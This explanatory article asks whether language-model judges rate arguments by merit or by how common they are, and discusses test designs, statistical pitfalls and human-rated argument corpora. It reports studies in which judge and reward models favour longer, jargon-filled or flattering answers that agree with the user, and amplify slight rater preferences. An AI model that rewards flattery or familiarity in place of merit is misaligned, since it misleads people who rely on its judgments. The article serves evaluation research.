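# Can language models tell how common an argument is from how good it is?

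## What makes an argument common and what makes it good

An argument is a claim and the reasons given for it. An objection to someone else's claim also counts as an argument. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from enormous collections of text. People now use them to judge arguments as well as write them, for example to grade an essay, rank the contributions to an online debate, or choose the better of two answers from another model. A language model in this role is called a *judge model*.

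The training text of language models contains some arguments many thousands of times and others hardly at all. A model judging an argument could therefore give it a high mark because its reasons support its conclusion well, or because its point, phrasing or conclusion appeared often in that text. Both can produce the same mark, so telling them apart requires carefully defined terms.

### Four arguments about capital punishment

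Capital punishment is a useful example because pollsters have asked people for the reasons behind their views. In *Americans*, Swift reported what 1,017 adults told Gallup in their own words in October 2014. Among opponents of the death penalty, the risk of a wrongful conviction was tied for second among the reasons given, behind the statement that it is wrong to take a life. That worry is also well founded. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know* briefing on innocence, from September 2026, lists 203 exonerations from American death rows since 1973. It also cites a 2014 estimate that courts had wrongly convicted at least 4.1% of the people they sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. A court cannot release a wrongly convicted prisoner who has already been executed. Someone can know all this and still support the death penalty, but they should be able to answer the argument.

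Among supporters of the death penalty, 14% told Gallup that executions save taxpayers money. Gallup polls between 2000 and 2003 put that share at 11% to 20%. The premise is false in the United States today. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *2021 Local Impact Statement Report* drew on studies from other states and put total spending on a capital case at two and a half to five times that on a noncapital one. In Indiana, a 2025 legislative review found that trying a capital case costs $290,022, against $36,173 for a case that seeks life without parole, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know* briefing on costs. Capital cases need more lawyers, longer trials and more appeals, and death rows are expensive to run. The exact multiple is uncertain because some studies cover only the costs before appeal, as Ballotpedia's *Is the death penalty more expensive than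 life in prison* points out. There is little doubt that capital cases cost more, though, and The Conversation's *The death penalty is getting more and more expensive* reports higher costs in every state-level study it reviewed. A supporter could reply that a state might cut the appeals to save money, but that is a different argument, and it is open to the objection that innocent prisoners could be executed.

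One argument that few people make against the death penalty is that it lets some criminals go free, because jurors reluctant to have someone executed may acquit a defendant they believe guilty. None of the reasons in Swift's account, on either side, mentions juries, and a poll is a reasonable though imperfect stand-in for what appears on the web. The argument is still respectable, because there is evidence for it. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871, a period in which England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. Because the dates differed by offence, they could compare the change in conviction rates where the penalty had been abolished with the change where it had not. Juries convicted more often after abolition, by 22 percentage points according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime*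 (2018), and the rise lasted. Modern American jurors may behave differently from those in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century London. *Possibility of death sentence has divergent effect on verdicts* (2015), a survey experiment in the United States, reported that the prospect of execution affects verdicts differently for Black and White defendants.

The last cell is for arguments that are both rare and bad. An invented example is that states should keep the death penalty because prison chaplains would otherwise get out of practice at giving last rites.

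| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Good or respectable | The state may execute an innocent person | Juries may acquit guilty defendants to avoid a death sentence |
| Weak | Execution is cheaper than prison | Chaplains would get out of practice at last rites |

A judge model that follows quality separates the rows of this table. One that follows frequency separates the columns.

### Merit, and what else people mean by quality

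The *merit* of an argument is how well its reasons support its conclusion, regardless of who accepts it or how often people make it. The cost argument has so little merit because a false reason supports nothing, and executions don't save money. If they did, that would be some reason to favor them.

*Persuasiveness* is how far an argument changes the minds of a given audience, so it can't be measured without specifying the audience. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) found that undecided people respond to different arguments than people with entrenched views do. In everyday use, a "strong" argument can mean either one that gains its audience's assent or one that *ought* to gain it, an ambiguity the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca noticed decades ago.

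Researchers who study arguments by computer usually work with a finer division. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories on offer, from Aristotle onwards, and sorted them under three headings:

- Logical quality, or cogency. The premises are rationally worthy of belief, they bear on the conclusion, and together they give enough support to draw it.
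- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness. The argument persuades its target audience, or strengthens an agreement that already exists. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all help.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness. The argument helps to resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting the counterarguments one could see coming.

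Researchers still use the scheme. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 language models which of two arguments was better on each of the three dimensions, one dimension at a time.

One example from Wachsmuth and colleagues shows how an argument's logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality can differ. The argument says that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life and that execution violates this right, leaving unstated the conclusion that the death penalty is wrong. It is logically good because the conclusion follows if the premises hold. It is rhetorically poor for people who are still upset about a particular murder, because many of them will balk at the first premise. Its dialectical quality is somewhere in between, since it addresses the central issue in the dispute but doesn't answer the obvious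 reply that a murderer forfeits the right. Such differences are easier to describe than to measure, because experts who score the same texts on all three dimensions tend to give scores that rise and fall together.

Merit is closest to the logical heading. The other two headings mention the audience. If an argument can be effective by strengthening agreement that already exists, then an argument for a popular conclusion starts with an advantage, and a judge model that rates it higher for "quality" is not mistaken by that definition. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), which gathers definitions of this kind, distinguishes arguments that are well reasoned from those that the target audience perceives as good. A study that asks a model only for "the better argument" does not specify which kind it means.

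### Three ways of being common

"Common" is as slippery as "good". It can refer to the point, to the words or to the people who agree.

An argument's *prevalence* is how often its point occurs in a body of text, in any wording. To measure this, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, had human annotators match thousands of crowd-written arguments on 28 topics to short "key points". On whether to ban homeschooling, 61 arguments made the point that ordinary schools are essential for social skills, and only 9 that ordinary schools teach better. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, later extracted key points automatically, with results comparable to a human expert's.

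*Predictability* is how much probability a language model gives to the exact words of a text. The usual measure is perplexity, and low perplexity means high predictability. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that came in position $i$, then a text of $n$ tokens has perplexity

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

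A perplexity of 10 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

*Consensus* is how many people accept an argument's conclusion, so a brilliant argument and a hopeless one for the same conclusion have the same consensus. In Gallup's 2014 poll, 63% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder, and that figure is the consensus for both the cost argument and the one about chaplains.

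Prevalence, predictability and consensus often rise together, but any one of them can be high while another is low. "The noose comes without an eraser" makes one of the most familiar points against capital punishment in words that few models would predict, so its prevalence is high and its predictability is low. The jury argument, written in the stock phrases of a newspaper editorial, has low prevalence and high predictability. The argument that the Moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave is prevalent, largely because people enjoy debunking it, but few readers accept the conclusion. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture children for fun, but hardly anyone writes down an argument for it. "Taxation is theft, because the state takes your money without your consent" is predictable enough that a model could finish it from the first three words, but most people would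 not abolish taxes.

An experiment on one of these properties may provide no evidence about the others. For example, a judge model that gives fluent wording higher scores may still score overused and new points the same.

### What a model learns from predicting text

The longest stage of building a language model, pretraining, repeats one exercise over a vast amount of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the loss would have been smaller.

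Training rewards a model for learning how frequent each continuation is. Suppose an opening phrase occurs many times in the training text, followed by one reason 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the model gives each reason a probability of 50%, its average loss is 0.69. If it gives the more common reason 99%, the average is 0.47, because the loss is large whenever the other reason appears. At 90% and 10% the average is 0.33, the lowest possible. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, regardless of which reason is better.

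Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found that Pythia-12B, an open model whose entire training text is public, was better at predicting text that had occurred more often in training. They took documents outside the training set, located every sequence of tokens that also occurred in training, and measured how well the model predicted the last token of each. For sequences longer than ten tokens, the loss was roughly half as large when the sequence had occurred in training, and the more often it had occurred, the lower the loss. They also noticed that the label "a)" is more than twice as frequent in the training text as "d)", which could bias any test that compares the probabilities of answer letters. Pythia is a small model by current standards, though developers still pretrain models by predicting text. A more important limit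 is that the study counted exact sequences, so it doesn't show whether a model tracks how often a point is made in different words.

A model can also learn about merit, because its training text includes referee reports, court judgments, teachers' comments and very many rebuttals. It can better predict the next line of a hostile review if it can find the flaw that the reviewer is about to name. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) expect such models to have often processed text from all the contexts that an informed judgment needs, but to lack knowledge of which considerations to prioritise in a given setting. On that view, wide exposure is mostly an asset. Still, pretraining rewards sensitivity to merit only where it helps to predict what someone wrote next, whereas sensitivity to frequency helps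 with that prediction everywhere.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly on human preferences. Raters read pairs of answers and choose the one they like better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ocampo and colleagues also use to rank arguments from pairwise comparisons. If two texts have strengths $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, the first wins with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. This stage gives the model a signal about which answers are *better*, which text prediction never supplies directly. But the signal reflects what persuaded the raters, perhaps on a quick reading, and raters may themselves favor familiar arguments. Developers also train models on mathematics and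 programming tasks, where a program can check the answer regardless of how popular it is, but no program can do this for arguments about the death penalty.

### Why frequency is evidence of merit, and why the evidence is weak

A judge model would have some reason to rely on frequency, because people tend to repeat arguments that strike them as good and drop the ones they have seen refuted. Good reasons also occur to many people independently. Bar-Haim and colleagues had a professional debater write up to seven key points for each side of each topic without seeing what the crowd had written, and those points covered 72.5% of the crowd's arguments. Arguments that matched one key point had an average quality score of 0.84, against 0.75 for those that matched none. This only weakly supports the idea that common points are better. The crowd workers who scored the arguments may like what they have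 heard before, the unmatched arguments were shorter, and the researchers had already removed every argument that scored below 0.5.

Some bad arguments get through the filter, too. Slogans spread because they are short. Members of a party or a church repeat its arguments partly to show whose side they are on, and a rebuttal from the other side may do little to stop them. Rebuttal can even make an argument more common, since critics have to state it in order to attack it, as with the flag on the Moon. The cost argument has survived in this way. Many of the studies that contradict it followed the 2008 recession, and in 2014 one supporter in seven still gave it as a reason. Good arguments can also be rare, because every new argument starts with only one person making it. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore doubt that an argument's prominence should count as a measure of its quality, citing the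 philosopher Trudy Govier's view that popularity is often not correlated with merit.

A judge that goes only by how common an argument is can often pick the better one, even if good arguments are only somewhat more likely to be common. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 60% of the good arguments on some topic are common, and 40% of the bad ones. If we draw one good and one bad argument at random, the good one is common and the bad one rare in 36% of draws (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse holds in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). A judge that always picks the common argument is therefore right in 69% of the draws where the two differ in frequency, without assessing the reasoning in either. Its errors would be systematic, since it would choose the cost argument over the jury argument every time.

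## How a test could separate merit from prevalence

Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same arguments. That comparison can fail to detect a judge that scores arguments only by how common they are.

### The score of a judge that ignores merit

Suppose a judge model's scores correlate 0.9 with prevalence and otherwise contain only random noise. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such tendency.) Suppose also that prevalence correlates 0.5 with quality as rated by humans. Prevalence is then the only link between the judge's scores and quality, so the two correlations multiply, and the scores correlate 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with quality. That looks like moderate agreement with the raters, even though the scores reflect only prevalence and noise. Published correlations with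 crowd ratings could likewise reflect prevalence rather than merit.

A judge model that gives higher scores to common arguments may only be measuring their quality. If quality and prevalence correlate at 0.5, a judge whose scores correlate 0.9 with quality and depend on nothing else will still correlate 0.45 with prevalence.

Something similar happens in real test sets. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used surface features alone to predict the labels in five public collections that researchers use to validate judge models. They predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels correctly, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Another set, RewardBench, was designed to remove the advantage of long answers by ensuring that the better answer was never the longer one. As a result, picking the shorter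 answer was right 59.7% of the time. Neither set consists of arguments, and prevalence was not among the features, but a judge can evidently match many of the labels without assessing content.

### Controlling for prevalence, and how it goes wrong

The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how far two quantities still go together once a third is held constant. For the judge's scores $J$, quality $Q$ and prevalence $P$, it is

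$$r_{JQ\cdot P}=\frac{r_{JQ}-r_{JP}\,r_{QP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JP}^2)(1-r_{QP}^2)}}.$$

For the blind judge, the numerator is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. For the judge that responds only to quality, the partial correlation is 0.87. With a perfect measure of prevalence, the method easily distinguishes the two judges.

Nobody has a perfect measure of prevalence. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from the thing measured, with the rest being noise. If prevalence is measured with a reliability of 0.5, every correlation with it shrinks by a factor of √0.5, or about 0.71. The judge's correlation with measured prevalence falls from 0.9 to 0.64, and that of quality falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The partial correlation becomes

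$$\frac{0.45-0.225}{\sqrt{0.595\times 0.875}}\approx 0.31.$$

The judge is as blind as before, but it now seems to track quality even after the researcher has "controlled for prevalence". Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give the general formula, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1965. Applied to the blind judge, it produces these values:

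| Reliability of the prevalence measure | Partial correlation of the blind judge with quality |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.45 |

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream and drowning. Both increase on hot days, and over 120 days the number of ice creams sold correlates 0.49 with deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. An incautious analyst would conclude that ice cream and drowning are connected by more than the weather.

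A larger sample makes the false result more likely to pass a significance test, because the leftover correlation is real and more data makes it easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, the test gives a false positive 76% of the time. This matters for judge models because scoring another ten thousand arguments costs little.

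When only the control is noisy, the spurious correlation always shrinks as the control's reliability improves, as Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*. Westfall and Yarkoni had found that false positives were most frequent at middling reliability, which seemed to imply that improving a very unreliable control could make the problem worse. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues traced that pattern to an assumption that the control and the predictor are equally unreliable.

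A researcher who knows the reliability can also work out what a blind judge would score and check whether the real judge does better. Sorjonen and colleagues propose a test of this kind for regression. Such a test makes real effects harder to detect. In one simulation with 100 observations and heavy confounding, an effect had to reach 0.64 instead of 0.12 to have an 80% chance of detection. The reliability is also hard to know. Counting points in two separate collections of text and correlating the counts would reveal sampling noise, but not errors that both counts share, such as overlooking every argument made through a metaphor.

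### Filling all four cells

A researcher can avoid much of this by choosing arguments so that merit and prevalence are unrelated in the sample. In this *crossed design*, the researcher puts many arguments in each of the four cells of the table in the capital punishment example.

1. Collect arguments on many topics and count how often each point occurs in a large body of text.
2. Have people who know the subject rate how well the reasons support the conclusion, without seeing the counts.
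3. Choose equal numbers of arguments for each cell, balanced for topic, conclusion, length and style.
4. Have new raters score the chosen arguments again.
5. Ask the judge model to score them, or to compare them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

The four capital punishment arguments would fail at the third step. Both good arguments oppose the death penalty and both weak ones support it, so a judge model could separate good from weak perfectly just by scoring arguments against the death penalty higher. A sound test needs good and weak arguments for the same conclusion, which also keeps consensus constant.

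The fourth step collects new ratings to check whether the "good and rare" and "good and common" cells match in quality. If rare arguments are somewhat worse on average, a given high first rating is more likely to come from a generous rater when the argument is rare than when it is common. The "good and rare" cell would then be slightly worse, and a judge model that accurately scored it lower would seem biased toward common arguments.

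Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a judge gives good arguments 8 when they are common and 6 when they are rare, and gives weak arguments 6 and 4. Merit and prevalence each add two points. This judge's scores would correlate fairly well with human ratings, but it can't tell a good rare argument from a weak common one, since both get 6. Those pairs are the most informative in the design, because a judge that follows merit gets them all right, one that follows prevalence gets them all wrong, and one that guesses gets about half right.

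Good but rare arguments are the hardest to collect for the test. They are easiest to find in specialist literature, so someone has to rewrite them in the same plain style as the other arguments. Otherwise the test would partly measure whether the judge rates academic writing more highly.

### Changing one property at a time

Two different arguments always differ in many ways. A *matched pair* avoids this by using two versions of one text that differ in a single property. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge's verdict on such pairs should change when an edit alters the relevant property and stay the same when it doesn't. Most earlier work checked only whether the verdict stayed the same, and a judge that gives every text the same mark passes that check perfectly.

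One study tried this on scientific claims, asking seven judge models whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more confident, such as by removing a "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, register or word order. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them and a third judged the claims, while three human annotators decided whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed. On average, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Whether a claim goes beyond its evidence is close to a question of merit, though single scientific claims are simpler than arguments.

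Anyone testing for prevalence should expect the trouble that Chen and colleagues had with their control edits. They wanted to add harmless padding, but their model kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known". In the first batch, the annotators judged that most of the padded sentences now made a different claim. An automatic filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed too much about longer versions, so the researchers dropped those versions. In a study of arguments, "as is well known" would be worse than padding because the judge would read that many people agree.

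*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used matched pairs to isolate five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both versions would carry the traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness needed expert knowledge, so the three judges for that feature were the researchers themselves.

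The study tested four reward models and three general-purpose models as judges, all of them now superseded. They chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 39%. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The general-purpose models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. The exception was lists, which the reward models chose about as often as people did.

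The reward models probably picked up these preferences from the human choices they were trained on. In a sample of those choices, people picked the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it, which is barely a preference. On the matched pairs, the amount of a feature correlated +0.36 on average with a strong reward model's choices, and −0.12 with people's. Reward models may therefore turn a slight preference in their training data into a strong one. If raters slightly prefer familiar arguments, the same could happen with prevalence, but the study didn't test that. Further training on pairs in which the answer with more of the feature lost reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of that improvement came from jargon and vagueness, and the estimates are rough because each feature had only 100 questions.

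Even careful rewriting usually changes more than one thing. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers under an instruction to touch on more aspects of the topic in less detail, so the two versions also differed in what they covered. Similarly, the obvious way to lower an argument's merit is to break one of its inferences, but hardly anyone makes the broken argument, so the edit also lowers its prevalence. A judge that followed only prevalence would pass a test made up of such edits, so the test also needs edits that repair a common fallacy and make the better version the rarer one.

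Changing prevalence while keeping merit fixed is harder, because an argument's prevalence depends on how often people make it. Paraphrasing the argument changes how predictable its text is, but not how common its point is. If a judge model scores the jury argument higher when it is phrased like a newspaper editorial than when it is put in unusual words, the model is reacting to wording. If it gives both versions the same score, it may still be marking the argument down because few people make it. The only way to change how often a model has been exposed to a point is to change its training text, and most researchers cannot retrain the model they want to test.

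### Two ratings from the same model

In another design, which needs no edits, researchers ask one model how well each argument's reasons support its conclusion and how often people make the point. They compare the merit answers with expert ratings and the prevalence answers with corpus counts. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the logic in 1959. Measurements of the same property by different methods should agree (*convergent validity*), and measurements of different properties should agree less (*discriminant validity*). Their multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations between the measurements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied it to language models' descriptions of their own personality.

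The figures below are invented and again assume a correlation of 0.5 between merit and prevalence. Model A distinguishes merit from prevalence, while Model B answers both questions using its estimate of how common the argument is.

| Question | Model A, correlation with expert merit | Model A, correlation with counts | Model B, correlation with expert merit | Model B, correlation with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
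| How good is the argument? | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| How common is it? | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Model B's merit ratings seem to track prevalence more than merit. Their 0.45 correlation with the experts' ratings would suggest some convergent validity on its own, but the next column shows that they correlate twice as strongly with the counts. Another of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, as listed in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), is that a rating should correlate more strongly with an independent measure of the same property than with the same rater's answers about a different property. Model A passes, since its two sets of answers would correlate at only about 0.25. Model B fails, since its two sets would correlate at about 0.81, far above 0.45.

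A model's two answers may also correlate because one general impression affects both, an error psychologists call *halo*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scoring, using a statistic meant to exclude real differences in essay quality. The judge models' ratings of different traits still correlated 0.26 on average (range 0.15 to 0.49). Human raters had the same problem, and on the two essay sets where the comparison was closest, no model was worse than the more halo-prone of the two people. Asking the two questions in separate conversations should reduce halo. It also avoids hinting that the two properties differ, since a model that rates both side by side might separate them more carefully than it does when someone simply asks which argument is better.

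### Counting how often a point is made

All of these designs except the paraphrase test need a measure of prevalence. The most direct way to measure it is to match arguments to key points and count the matches. Bar-Haim and colleagues had eight annotators look at each argument and accepted a match when at least 60% of them agreed. For 22.8% of the arguments, no answer reached 60% agreement. For example, some annotators matched the argument that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push them on their children to the difficulty of regulating homeschools, while others matched it to parents' lack of qualifications. The count for each key point depends on how such arguments are handled.

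The method is also weakest on rare points, where the crossed design needs it most. After the matching, Bar-Haim and colleagues discarded every key point with fewer than three arguments, 135 of the 378, which makes sense for a summary but not for this test. In their automatic version, they first dropped the 10% of arguments that a quality classifier scored lowest, then took candidate key points from short comments that the classifier scored highly. These filters make the prevalence count depend partly on quality, so researchers would have to remove them before using the count here.

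How common a point is also depends on how broadly it is defined. "The justice system makes mistakes" and "DNA tests have cleared prisoners on death row" could be one point or two. The automatic system uses a threshold to decide whether two comments make the same point. When Bar-Haim and colleagues applied to product reviews the threshold they had tuned on arguments, about 90% of the comments on most topics fell under a single key point, so they raised it from 0.856 to 0.999. A careful study would report its results at several thresholds. It would also have to count arguments in text like the model's training data, since Bar-Haim and colleagues counted arguments that crowd workers wrote on request, which may differ from what a model met in training.

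Searching the training corpus solves that last problem for models whose training text is public. The index that Merrill and colleagues built covers the 334 billion tokens of the Pile, a large open collection, and the time a search takes doesn't grow with the size of the collection. The index finds only exact sequences of tokens, so a search for "may execute an innocent person" will miss a text that makes the same point with the image of a noose without an eraser. It also counts every copy of a text, so a newspaper column reprinted by a thousand websites would make its argument look very common. The Pile does contain copies. For 2.4% of the documents its makers had set aside for testing, at least the first 1,000 tokens also appeared word for word in the training portion. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their training text, so a search for those models has to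 use an open corpus instead. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) did this with the FineWeb collections, estimating how much a judge model already knew about a text from how often the text's rarest word appeared in them. That estimate is quick to compute, but it would reveal little about the jury argument, which contains no rare words.

Perplexity is the easiest of the three measures to compute because it needs a model but no corpus. It reflects how common the wording is, but also spelling, style, topic and much else, so its reliability as a measure of prevalence would be low. The table of partial correlations shows how high a blind judge could then score. The most promising approach is probably to combine methods by searching an open corpus for passages with a similar meaning, removing copies, and having people or a model check which ones make the same point.

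### The closest study so far

No published study seems to cross the measured prevalence of arguments with independent ratings of their merit. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, and had language models write thousands more on the same questions. A model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which essays in a debate made substantially the same one. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of pairs.

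Kim and colleagues tested whether automatic evaluators prefer essays whose main argument is shared with at least one other essay or essays whose argument is unique. They used 102 debates that had both kinds, and ran six evaluators separately on essays written by people and by models. In all twelve comparisons, the evaluators favored the shared arguments in most debates, and eleven of the results were statistically significant. Skywork, a reward model, favored them in 74.7% of debates with human-written essays. For a judge model that scored 15 aspects of argument quality, the figure was 62.0%. Skywork and another reward model still preferred shared arguments when they saw only a statement of the main argument, so the preference isn't only due to how the essays were written.

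These results fit a bias toward common arguments, but they fit equally well with evaluators that respond only to merit, if arguments that several writers make independently tend to be better. Kim and colleagues say that they measured diversity, not quality. Their measure of prevalence is also coarse, since each debate had only about five human essays. An argument that only one of five invited writers made might still be common on the web, particularly if the editors chose writers who would disagree.

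Much of the material for a fuller test already exists, since Bar-Haim and colleagues have key points and crowd quality scores for more than 6,000 arguments. Researchers would still need to collect new expert ratings of merit and restore the rare points and low-scoring arguments missing from that data.

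## What human ratings of arguments measure

Researchers test whether judge models follow merit by comparing the models' judgments with human ratings, which mostly come from a few existing collections. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, gathered short comments from two debate websites, createdebate.com and procon.org, and paid crowd workers to compare them two at a time. Wachsmuth and colleagues then had three experts score 320 of those comments on 15 dimensions, including overall quality. This is the Dagstuhl corpus, named after the seminar where the work began. At IBM, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, paid some people to write arguments and others to judge them one by one. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, compared arguments in pairs,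 as Habernal and Gurevych had, to build the Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus.

| Collection | Arguments | Judgments | What raters decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | 1,052 in the final ranking | 16,927 pairs, five crowd workers each | Which of two arguments for the same side is more convincing |
| Wachsmuth and colleagues (Dagstuhl) | 320 | Three experts per argument | A score from 1 to 3 on each of 15 dimensions |
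| Gretz and colleagues (IBM) | 30,497 on 71 topics | Ten crowd workers per argument | Whether to recommend the argument to a friend for a speech |
| Gienapp and colleagues (Webis) | 1,271 on 20 topics | 41,859 comparisons by crowd workers | Which of two arguments has the higher logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality |

### What the questions asked for

Habernal and Gurevych told their workers to be objective and not to judge the truth of the proposition. In one pair, the first argument for compulsory physical education was that 112,000 people had died so far that year from lack of exercise. The second was that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. Four of the five workers chose the first, for reasons such as its use of statistics and its focus on health. The fifth called it a tie because neither argument included evidence. None of the five questioned whether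 the number was right. If workers generally read the instructions this way, the claim that executions save money could be rated highly against other arguments for the death penalty.

Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that these labels reflect rhetorical effectiveness. That is fair, but the workers clearly cared about merit too. In the 200 written reasons that Habernal and Gurevych read, workers often praised an argument for giving evidence, explaining its reasoning or staying coherent.

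The IBM question is further from merit. Workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument, as it stood, in a speech for or against the topic, regardless of their own opinion. An argument can suit a speech partly because the audience already knows it. Two of the arguments with the highest possible score are that payday loans trap people in debt with high interest rates, and that racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor. Both are reasonable, but also among the first things most people would say on those topics. An argument for subsidised student loans, written in broken English, scored 0.05 out of 1. IBM also limited arguments to 210 characters, which puts a rare point that needs explaining at a disadvantage. The jury argument against capital punishment fits within that limit, but the evidence from the Old Bailey doesn't.

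To check what their scores measured, Gretz and colleagues had three experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten of Wachsmuth's dimensions. The highest- and lowest-scoring fifths differed most in relevance to settling the issue (by 0.72 on a three-point scale) and in effectiveness (by 0.64). For an earlier IBM collection, the question was even closer to one about popularity. Workers had to say which argument "would have been preferred by most people", according to Gienapp and colleagues.

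The Dagstuhl experts did judge merit, scoring cogency and each of its three conditions separately. They were much stricter than the crowd, and most of the arguments the crowd found most convincing fell short of their standard for support. Half of the 320 texts were crowd favourites, the five most convincing for each side of each issue, but a majority of the experts gave only 13 texts the top score for sufficient support and gave 172 the lowest.

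### How far raters agree

The experts often disagreed. Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Even the two experts who agreed most on cogency reached only 0.44, and all three gave the same cogency score to just 40% of the texts. The highest agreement between two experts on overall quality was 0.51. The researchers had already refined the guidelines after a trial in which seven raters reached at most 0.22 on any dimension.

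An expert's scores on different dimensions were more closely related than different experts' scores on the same dimension. On average, the correlation between an expert's cogency and effectiveness scores was 0.81. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.44 agreement between experts on cogency, but it should not be far above 0.44 if an expert's errors on the two dimensions were independent. Much of the 0.81 is probably a halo effect, in which an expert's overall impression of an argument influences both scores. By Campbell and Fiske's criterion, the cogency scores are not a clean measure of merit, even though the experts were asked the right question. Averaging the experts' scores reduces the problem, but three experts are too few to remove it.

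Length may also distort the scores. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained programs to predict scores on the 15 dimensions from the text alone. They had moderate success on most dimensions but warned that a length bias in the corpus limited the validity of their results.

Individual IBM workers hardly agreed at all about quality. Gretz and colleagues used κ, another measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found an average of 0.12. The same workers reached 0.83 on which side an argument supported, so they were reading the texts. Averaging ten judgments helps. When the researchers split the ten workers into two groups of five, the two sets of scores correlated 0.42. The usual formula for combining two halves (Spearman–Brown) then gives the full set a reliability of

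$$\frac{2\times 0.42}{1+0.42}\approx 0.59.$$

A judge model that perfectly measured what the workers' scores have in common would correlate with them at only about √0.59, or 0.77. This is the *ceiling* for this collection, the highest correlation we could expect a judge model to reach.

Habernal and Gurevych reported no standard agreement figure. In their pilot study, the most reliable worker's choice for each pair of arguments matched the estimated correct answer 93.5% of the time. That worker's vote was also used to estimate the correct answer, which made a match more likely.

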